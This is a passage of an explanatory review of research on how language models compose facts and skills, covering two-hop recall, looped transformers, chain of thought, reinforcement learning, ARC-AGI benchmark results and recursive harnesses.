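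Two results support the explanation. First, on single-fact questions, a linear formula predicted the final layer's vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, so the upper layers were doing little more than translating that vector. The formula fitted two-hop questions much less well. Second, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the missing single facts, giving them these facts as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

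This slightly changes the account by Biran and colleagues. The upper layers may lack a particular fact, but the model may also not have learned to look it up there because training didn't require it.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer, such as the Universal Transformer, passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. Looping should help with two-hop questions because the layers that hold the second fact run again after the network has found the middle item. An ordinary transformer would need a second copy of that fact in a later layer.

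When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their network share weights with the bottom four, it succeeded on all four kinds of question. But Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that this kind of weight sharing, called looping, is not always enough. They invented two groups of 500 items, with ten facts about each item. The training data included all the individual facts about both groups, but two-hop sentences about only the first. The test used two-hop questions about the second group, whose items had never served as middle items in training. A plain looped transformer, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a recent looped design called DiscoLoop all scored 1.2 per cent or less.

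Zhang and Chen point out that plain looped transformers have succeeded in studies with about 7 to 13 two-hop facts for each one-hop fact. Their own study had between two and four. Whether looping works may therefore depend on how much two-hop training the model gets.

Baton is a family of looped transformers designed to make the second lookup as easy as possible. Suppose the question is "Ann's mother's birthplace is" and the first pass finds that Ann's mother is Beth. A plain looped transformer passes this on only as part of an internal vector, in whatever form the first pass produced. Baton converts it into the input vector for the word "Beth" and makes that available to the second pass. The second pass can then process the question much like "Beth's birthplace is", a form the model learned from the single facts.

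When training rewarded only the final answers, two of the three Baton versions reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on the second group and finished at 96 per cent or above. Zhang and Chen then changed one of them to pass on the internal vector without converting it. Accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, although the first pass still identified the right middle item for at least 99.9 per cent of questions. This is strong evidence that the second lookup in these networks depends on the form in which the middle item arrives.

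### What next-word training does to the skill

Language models learn to predict every word, not just answers. After "Ann's mother's", the network must also predict the next word, which could be "birthplace", "employer" or any other relation. Training on every word prevented one of the two successful Baton versions from learning the task. The position where it should have worked out "Beth" was being trained to predict "birthplace" instead. When Zhang and Chen removed only that target, average peak accuracy rose from 0 to 93 per cent, though accuracy later fell to 6 per cent.

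The other successful version works out the middle item in a separate stream that has no word to predict. It learned the skill, with an average peak of 78 per cent, but then lost much of it and finished at 49 per cent. The six runs ended between 14 and 86 per cent.

While its accuracy was falling, the network still answered every single-fact question about the second group correctly, and in most runs the first pass still found nearly all the middle items. The errors came from the second lookup. The decline remained when Zhang and Chen replaced the unpredictable next words with their true probabilities, so chance patterns in the training sentences were not the only cause. It disappeared when they also trained on only the answer in each two-hop sentence.

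No one yet knows why predicting those other words damages the second lookup. The networks had only about 3.4 million parameters and saw a single sentence pattern, so larger models may behave differently. With another way of encoding word positions, accuracy also fell when networks were trained on answers alone, from a peak of 99 per cent to 82 per cent. But the result shows that testing a network trained only on answers can overstate what it would learn if trained as a language model.

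Looping may already help a much larger model combine facts. In September 2026, Subramani gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 multi-hop prompts and told it to answer at once. Subramani estimates its limit at roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests that looping may be one reason, since each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. However, Raschka describes Astra's looped design as a rumour, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

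### Facts in the prompt

Attention at any layer can retrieve a fact stated in the prompt, whereas a fact stored in the weights is tied to particular layers. With facts in the prompt, it should therefore matter less if the middle item appears only in a late layer. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the failures with stored facts did not extend to facts in the prompt.

But a model can fail to join two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The two-hop test gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", then matches three other people to them, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

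When the prompt stated the year directly, every type of model was at least 99 per cent accurate. On the two-hop version, all but the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of 33 per cent, the expected score from guessing among the three years. Those transformers scored about 50 per cent, the same as a model that could rule out one year and guess between the other two. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

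The models seem to have failed because they had not learned to use the result of one lookup in the next. The facts were in the prompt, so the failures cannot come from facts stored in the wrong layers. A shortage of layers is also unlikely, since the models had between 24 and 32 and two lookups need very few in principle. The models were fairly small and had only been pretrained, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. For models of any size, Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before pretraining reaches a trillion tokens, so that a model starts learning to join facts while it is still acquiring them.

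## What changes when a model writes out its steps?

A language model that cannot combine two facts in a single step can often do so after writing the first one down. The steps a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, split an unfamiliar problem into smaller, familiar ones, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

### One chain, with and without steps

Suppose a model has learned three functions on strings, each on its own: *f* reverses the string, *g* doubles every letter, and *h* removes the first letter. It now has to work out *h*(*g*(*f*(cab))). If it writes out its steps, it faces three small questions:

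| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f* of cab | bac |
| 2 | *g* of bac | bbaacc |
| 3 | *h* of bbaacc | baacc |

The model was trained on questions like each of these. Once it has written "bac", that string is part of its input, and the model can use every layer again to apply the next function. This prevents some of the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, in which the middle result was computed too late for the remaining layers to use it.

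If the model doesn't write out its steps, it has to take all three functions into account before it writes the first letter of its answer. It may also have to learn many chains of functions separately, whereas a model that writes its steps only has to learn the functions and how to apply the next one to the latest result.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the same saving for multiplication. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can work out 7 × 26 in four steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The memory needed to answer directly grows with the square of the number of digits, but with written steps it stays almost constant.

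Multiplying without written steps is hard because each digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the input. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten single-digit products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which determine the carry. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a model with ordinary fine-tuning failed to track these long-range dependencies. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can now do over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones.

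Writing out steps does not remove every difficulty. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models still did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. Path ambiguity can remain when a later step also depends on an earlier input.

### Prompts that split the problem

In 2022, researchers found that they could get language models to write out their steps by including a few worked examples in the prompt. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, often failed when the new problem was longer than the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a two-stage remedy. The model first lists easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

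For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the subproblems are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". To solve the third, the model only has to repeat its answer to the second three times. Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of how to split commands and 14 of how to translate them. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that eight examples are enough for splitting because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules.

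On SCAN's length split, a GPT-3 model called code-davinci-002 scored 99.7 per cent with this method. It scored 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same 14 translation examples but did not split the commands first. Prompting without written steps scored about the same, at 16.7 per cent. Written steps therefore helped only when they divided the long command into pieces the model could handle.

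The examples demonstrated this division, so the model did not have to discover it. They also covered the meanings of all SCAN's words. The result shows that a language model can apply a good decomposition to much longer commands. Lake and Baroni required more than this of their networks. Even with this help, two other GPT-3 models scored only 76 and 61 per cent with the same prompts.

### How errors compound

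If a model gets each step right with probability *s*, and one mistake ruins the answer, then it gets all *n* steps right with probability *s*ⁿ. Small differences in *s* matter a great deal in long chains:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this kind of argument to suggest that transformers might be inherently limited on long compositional tasks. At the time, GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. Models could often carry out single operations but failed to combine them correctly. They also used shortcuts that got parts of wrong answers right. For instance, the last digit of a product can be found from the last digits of the two numbers alone.

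Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and separately on problems with every step written out. Both versions were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones. Much longer training runs, which cost $50,000 without steps and $40,000 with them, did not help.

Compounding errors cannot explain all of these failures, because individual steps may become less reliable in longer problems. Zhou and colleagues' results on another task let us separate the two effects. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine" gives "ke". The prompts showed lists of two and three words.

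| Method | 4 words | 12 words, if accuracy per word stayed the same | 12 words, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84% | 60% | 32% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 83% | 74% |

The middle column is the four-word accuracy cubed, since twelve words need three times as many steps. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell well below this prediction, so each step must have become less reliable. Least-to-most prompting came closer because each step adds only one letter to the previous answer. Most of its errors dropped or added a letter, as when the model joined "dte" and "w" to give "dte".

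The formula also assumes that *s* cannot get very close to 1 and that nothing corrects mistakes, but neither has to be true. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small recurrent networks to use tools and follow the steps of long addition. After training on five-digit examples, they added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. One network, Mamba, also learned to multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits by one- or two-digit numbers with high accuracy, after training on much shorter ones. A model can also check its work, or a harness can check each result before the next call.

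These results show that training on short worked examples can produce a procedure that works on much longer problems. They don't contradict Dziri and colleagues' measurements. Long addition is an easy case in one respect, because every step has the same form and the steps always come in the same order.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Many recent models learn to write useful steps through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely, without anyone having to supply the steps.

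In the most common method here, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the score that determines how training treats a solution is

`(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards`

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solutions score about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

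Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model never composes successfully, but it may greatly improve a model that occasionally succeeds. This matters for the dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches composition or only selects abilities the model already has.

### New skill or selection?

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", to Llama 3.1 8B. The model first practised each function separately. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of two functions, and tested it on chains of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

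Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90 per cent but left accuracy on chains of three or more near zero, so practising the functions separately was not enough.

Yuan and colleagues also found that imitation was not enough. They repeatedly collected the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems and trained it to reproduce them. The trained model solved only 15 per cent of new chains of two functions, compared with 64 per cent after reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6 per cent of chains of three.

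The kind of error changed too. Before reinforcement learning on chains, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and in most errors the model understood the chain correctly but applied a function wrongly.

When given more attempts, the original model started to catch up with the one trained by reinforcement learning on chains of one and two functions, but on chains of five the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, that gap should have closed with enough attempts. Training on string chains also raised accuracy on three-number arithmetic puzzles from 17 to 35 per cent, provided the model had already practised simple arithmetic puzzles.

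Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Select and Improve*. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, while in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. A composed problem linked several of these, so the answer to part 1 became a number in part 2.

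One version of a model was trained only on worked examples of separate problems, while another was also trained on two-part examples. Both then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version trained on two-part examples improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
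|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights |
| Worked examples beforehand | single functions | separate problems, with or without two-part ones |
| Problems in reinforcement learning | chains of two | chains of three to five |
| Result without composed worked examples | clear gain, including on longer chains | no gain |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with the earlier result. The most likely explanation is the size of the first increase in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. The smaller model went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three parts, where success may have been too rare to learn from. Starting it on two-part problems would test this, though the models and tasks also differ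 in other ways.

A third study fits this explanation. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models to write programs that transform coloured grids. When models had first trained on worked examples that each used only one operation, reinforcement learning produced no successful two-operation programs. When models had already learned some composition from worked examples, reinforcement learning helped them solve slightly more problems but did not extend their ability to programs with three or four operations.

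Composition equivalence can spoil training data as well as tests, so the worked examples also had to require composition. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which the language can do in one operation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on two-operation programs with such shortcuts solved 0.6 per cent of new two-operation problems within 64 attempts. When trained on programs with no shorter equivalent, it solved 18.3 per cent.

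Better selection among methods a model already knows can also raise accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model had seen two ways of solving arithmetic problems, working forwards and working backwards, but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which to use for each kind of problem and raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47 to 96 per cent. A model that had seen only the forward method improved from 57 to 58 per cent with the same training.

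The studies support a position between the two sides. Reinforcement learning can turn occasional composition into a more reliable skill that extends to new parts and longer chains. But no study shows reinforcement learning creating this skill in a model that could not compose at all, and all the models had already seen many composed procedures in pretraining.

### Longer chains and new structures

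Most of these tests use chains in which each step feeds the next. A model can get better at following longer chains without learning to connect parts in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) therefore tests these two abilities separately with the number puzzle Countdown. For example, if the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, a correct answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

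Each answer has a tree structure that shows which operations feed into which. Park and colleagues treated expressions such as *A* + *B* + *C* and *C* + *B* + *A* as the same pattern. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, making all patterns about equally common.

The test of length used larger puzzles. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. The model with 7 billion weights did only slightly better, at 75 and 45 per cent. The models soon produced most five-number patterns at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

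To test generalisation to new structure, Park and colleagues kept the puzzle size fixed and removed every puzzle based on *A*/*B* + *C* from this stage of training, including four-number extensions such as *A*/(*B* + *C*) + *D*. The model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. However, even before this stage, the model could write such expressions but rarely did so for the right puzzle, so much of what it learned was when to use them.

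Some structures were harder than others even at the same length. The table shows how often the models' four-number expressions were correct when the last operation was a division:

| Numbers before and after the division sign | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 91% |
| Three and one | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | 61% | 80% |

To write *A*/(*B* − *C*/*D*), a model has to write the division sign before the complicated part that follows. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. It was weaker in the larger model, which for subtraction did slightly better with one operand before the minus sign and three after it than with three before and one after.

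In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the structure, using operations on lists, trees and other ways of storing data. A single-step task might be to insert a number into a list, while a composed task might be to insert one number, delete another and then insert a third, with each later operation acting on the changed list.

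Training on single operations gave small gains on sequences that repeated one operation, and almost none when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on whole sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations. The gap was largest on tasks that split into branches and later combined their results. Even the model trained on composed tasks got much worse as these problems grew, because it had to find and match results from different places in its written work. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

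### Joining ordinary maths problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried composed training on school and competition maths in *Composition-RL*. They joined two existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. If the first answer, X, was 7 and the second problem contained the number 1, they replaced the 1 with Y and added "Y is 6 less than X". The model had to solve the first problem to find Y.

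Training used pairs of problems, and one test used chains of three. The scores are percentages:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 69 |
| 8 | 46 | 74 |
| 14 | 70 | 80 |
| 30 | 58 | 78 |

The 30-billion-parameter model uses only some of its weights for each token, which may be why it started below the 14-billion one. The gains are in handling longer chains, since a chain of three has the same structure as a pair, with one more link. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with wording that ordinary problems do not use.

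On ordinary benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1 per cent after ordinary training and 30.3 per cent after training on the same number of joined problems. Two controls suggest that the dependency between the problems matters. The average was 24.8 per cent when the two problems were placed side by side with no link, and 28.0 per cent when they were linked but the model was given the intermediate value.

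Joining problems also helps by making them harder. During ordinary training, the model soon solved about three quarters of the problems on every attempt, so it learned nothing more from them. Many of these became useful for training again once they were joined.

### Equal knowledge, unequal composition

Models that know the same facts can differ greatly in how well they combine them. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about historical dates, such as which of two events came first or how to rank four events. They counted a question only if the model could consistently recall every date under different wordings and answer each subquestion separately.

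Three models answered 88 to 90 per cent of the single-fact questions consistently. On questions that needed two facts, Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers, made no errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 12 per cent wrong, and DeepHermes, trained to imitate written reasoning, got 47 per cent wrong. There were only about 20 questions per model, and the models differ in more than their final training.

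Yu and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions in three ways. The original model failed 70 per cent of the questions with four facts. The failure rate was 77 per cent after training to imitate written reasoning, 64 per cent after training to imitate only the answers, and 24.5 per cent after reinforcement learning, which barely changed the model's knowledge of the facts.

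The improvement carried over only weakly to questions with more facts than those in training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| Facts per question in reinforcement learning | Two facts | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12 | 70 | 79 | 81 |
| Two and four | 4 | 25 | 60 | 74 |
| Two, four and six | 0 | 9 | 28 | 72 |
| Two, four, six and eight | 0 | 8 | 21 | 36 |

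The last two versions also trained for longer, but both had the same amount of training. Adding questions with eight facts halved the errors on such questions, whereas training on questions with up to six had barely reduced them. Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found much stronger transfer to greater lengths.

The limited space for written steps may explain part of the difference. The standard prompt specified one to four short sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room to compare eight dates. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures they retested. Its error rate no longer rose steadily with the number of facts, and was between 19 and 29 per cent for questions with four, six and eight facts.

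Longer reasoning helped more with some kinds of question than others. The model's error rate fell to 4 per cent when ranking events by date, but was still 53 per cent when picking out which events came before or after another.

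## How well do the strongest models of 2026 compose?

The models in most of those experiments are small by current standards. The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of the best-known puzzles designed to require new combinations of rules. They use long written reasoning and often a harness, a program that sets the input for each call to the language model and combines the results. This makes it hard to tell how much of the composing the network itself does. Developers also rarely disclose the training data, so it is hard to tell how new the combinations are to the network.

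### Puzzles with several rules at once

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry.

In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, a single transformation was often enough, such as letting every object fall to the bottom. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, designed the new puzzles to test composition, in four main ways:

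| What the puzzle combines | Example |
|---|---|
| Several rules at once | Crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it |
| Steps that depend on earlier steps | Place objects one by one, with each position depending on the last |
| A rule and a condition | Stack shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outlines |
| A rule and a symbol | Give each shape the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes |

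The solver has to discover a new combination of familiar operations (cropping, resizing and matching shapes) from a few examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, reports an average of 2.7 transformations per puzzle, compared with 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1.

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a score so low that Chollet and colleagues treat it as noise. The drop reflects more than composition, because the new puzzles also have larger grids and more objects. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent in November, with the best Gemini 4 and Claude models at about 94. In the foundation's own tests, at least two people solved each puzzle, but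 people solved only 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted.

### Which combinations are new to the model?

ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their answers, but it may still have trained on the same combinations of rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, few combinations of the usual rules in the test would be new to the model.

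The foundation believes that this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much of it the model saw or which combinations of rules it contained.

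Measures such as compound divergence and shared equivalence require the full training set, so outsiders cannot calculate them for GPT-6.2. Even with the data, they would have to decide when two puzzles use the same combination, which is much harder for pictures than for commands generated by a grammar. Researchers who need to know what a model has seen usually train their own. For example, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) pretrained a transformer on a known distribution of symbol-rewriting chains before applying reinforcement learning.

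The scores would still mean something if a model had practised on millions of puzzles, because Redhardt et al. and Moisio et al. found that networks learn to recombine parts when training includes many different combinations. Such a model might have memorised the common combinations, learned to combine rules in general, or done some of each. We could not tell which from a high score on similar puzzles.

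### Games without instructions

The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private test games different from the public ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the actions do and how to win. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. For example, a game might introduce pushable blocks, then switches that open doors, and then require the player to push a block onto a switch.

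The score for each level is the number of actions a typical person needs divided by the number the model takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. Later levels count for more in the total. A total of 70 per cent could mean that a model finished every level with about 20 per cent more actions than a person, or that it was as efficient as a person on the levels it finished but failed some of the later ones.

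At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5 per cent. Such a low score provides little evidence about composition, because a player that never works out the goal of an early level does not reach the later levels, which combine mechanics. High scores provide better evidence because they require success on those later levels.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The best Gemini 4 model had scored 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize.

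Models with similar scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can score very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 84 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 82 per cent and 3 per cent. Differences in harness may explain part of the gap, because the leaderboard includes results from both standard and adapted harnesses.

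### The same network in two harnesses

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores are percentages:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
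|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Both columns use the same weights, and the adapted harness adds no strategy for playing the games, so the lower scores cannot come from a network that is unable to combine the mechanics. More likely, the model loses track of what it has already worked out. OpenAI had made a similar case for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old context.

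A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on a different game it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such gains do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and it bars harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 from its official leaderboard.

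GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it combines what it has learned. During one game it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in a notation it had made up while playing. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for two mechanisms, and the plan applies three operations to them in order. A notation like this lets the model reuse names and operations in new plans. However, ARC Prize picked out these notes as striking examples, so they may not be typical. They also show how the model composes in writing rather than within a single pass through the network.

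### Letting a program do the composing

In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (2026), Zhang and Khattab argue that frontier transformers are still poor at compositional generalisation. They think developers compensate by training on ever more environments and ever longer tasks, and that a good harness could do the composing instead. In a related paper with Li, *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis* (April 2026), they argued that people use individual calls badly and so get far less out of existing models than they could.

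The ARC scores do not refute the claim about transformers, because GPT-6.2 depends on written reasoning, which Zhang and Khattab count as an early form of scaffolding. Tests without written steps address the claim more directly. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can join four or five facts without them, which suggests that the strongest networks have some limited ability to compose on their own.

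Zhang and Khattab's proposed harness is a recursive language model (RLM), which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models*. Suppose someone wants to know how many of 10,000 emails contain a link:

1. The harness stores the emails in a variable, as a program would store a file. The main model sees the question but not the emails.
2. The main model writes a short program that cuts the emails into chunks and calls a language model on each one to count the links.
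3. The program stores the answers in another variable and adds them up.

Each call sees only a few emails, which models already handle well, even if the whole problem is unfamiliar. The main model's job also stays familiar, since it can write nearly the same program for 100 emails or 10,000, or for customer reviews. Marincat's masked systems gained from a similar restriction, in which each call read only its own instruction.

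### How far the strategy transfers

Zhang and Khattab trained models to work in this way. According to Hurley's *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (2026), they reported that models trained on short inputs still worked on inputs 8 to 32 times longer, and that a strategy learned in one domain carried over to other domains that can be broken down in the same way. MIT CSAIL, where Zhang and Khattab work, gives the example of finding facts hidden in a long text. An ordinary model trained to find two facts fails with eight, but an RLM can handle that many.

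Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After training on 32,000-token inputs from TREC, a question dataset, it could handle TREC inputs of 256,000 tokens and spam-detection inputs of 128,000. This is useful productivity, but all the tasks involve splitting the material, processing each piece and combining the answers, so the results do not show that a model can invent a suitable program when a problem has to be divided differently.

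Hurley tested whether the learned strategy would carry over to a task where it gives the wrong answer. In one task, the model counted emails with certain features, so adding the totals from each chunk gave the right answer. In the other, it counted the different people who had sent emails. If Alice and Bob sent emails in the first chunk and Alice, Bob and Carol sent some in the second, adding gives 2 + 3 = 5 senders instead of 3.

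Hurley compared a Qwen3 model with a copy trained for use as an RLM, on 13 pairs of tasks with two random seeds. With RLM training, accuracy rose from 54 to 77 per cent on the first task and fell from 81 to 77 per cent on the second. These results neither confirm nor rule out harmful transfer. The difference looked like such transfer but came mostly from one seed, and both models double-counted senders in just 3 of 26 runs. Hurley also did not measure whether the main model treated the two tasks alike, which the hypothesis requires.

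### Problems whose parts a model can solve

LongCoT, a 2026 benchmark, tests frontier models on composition more directly. Its problems consist of subproblems that models can solve separately, but many subproblems need the answers to earlier ones. When the benchmark appeared, frontier models scored below 10 per cent overall. Zhang and Khattab used an easier version with 500 problems in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. The scores are percentages:

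| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 as an RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 |

The gains in logic and chess are weak evidence of better composition, because an RLM can solve many of these problems by running a standard search program. In mathematics and computer science, it often tried possibilities one by one until it ran out of time. It sometimes split a problem sensibly but rarely checked the answers to the parts.

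LongCoT concluded that RLMs struggle when many results depend on one another. Zhang and Khattab replied that a program can easily represent such dependencies and that the model had merely made poor choices. They had another AI system, Claude Code, read the failed attempts and write advice. It described the structure of the problems and warned against trying every possibility. With this advice, the RLM's overall score rose to 65.6 per cent. Similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 without the harness.

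This supports Zhang and Khattab's reply, since the same model and harness could solve many more problems with better instructions. But the advice supplied much of the decomposition, as the worked examples did in least-to-most prompting. It was also based on failures on the same set of problems, so the higher score may not carry over to new ones. GPT-5.2 is also several releases behind GPT-6.2, and these results do not show how well the newest models would choose a decomposition themselves.

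### Composing with pictures

*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers* (October 2026), a study from Prime Intellect's research residency, applies the idea to questions about pictures. The harness lets a model crop, enlarge and measure parts of an image, so the model can break a complicated question into several simple ones. The study tested this on *WorldBench*, a set of 2,000 questions. The best model that WorldBench's creators tried scored 64.0 per cent.

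The Chinese news site DoNews summarised the results in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (2026). Without the harness, larger models were more accurate on a single attempt than smaller ones, but they solved about the same share of questions at least once in eight attempts. With the harness, Qwen models solved more questions at least once, but their single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

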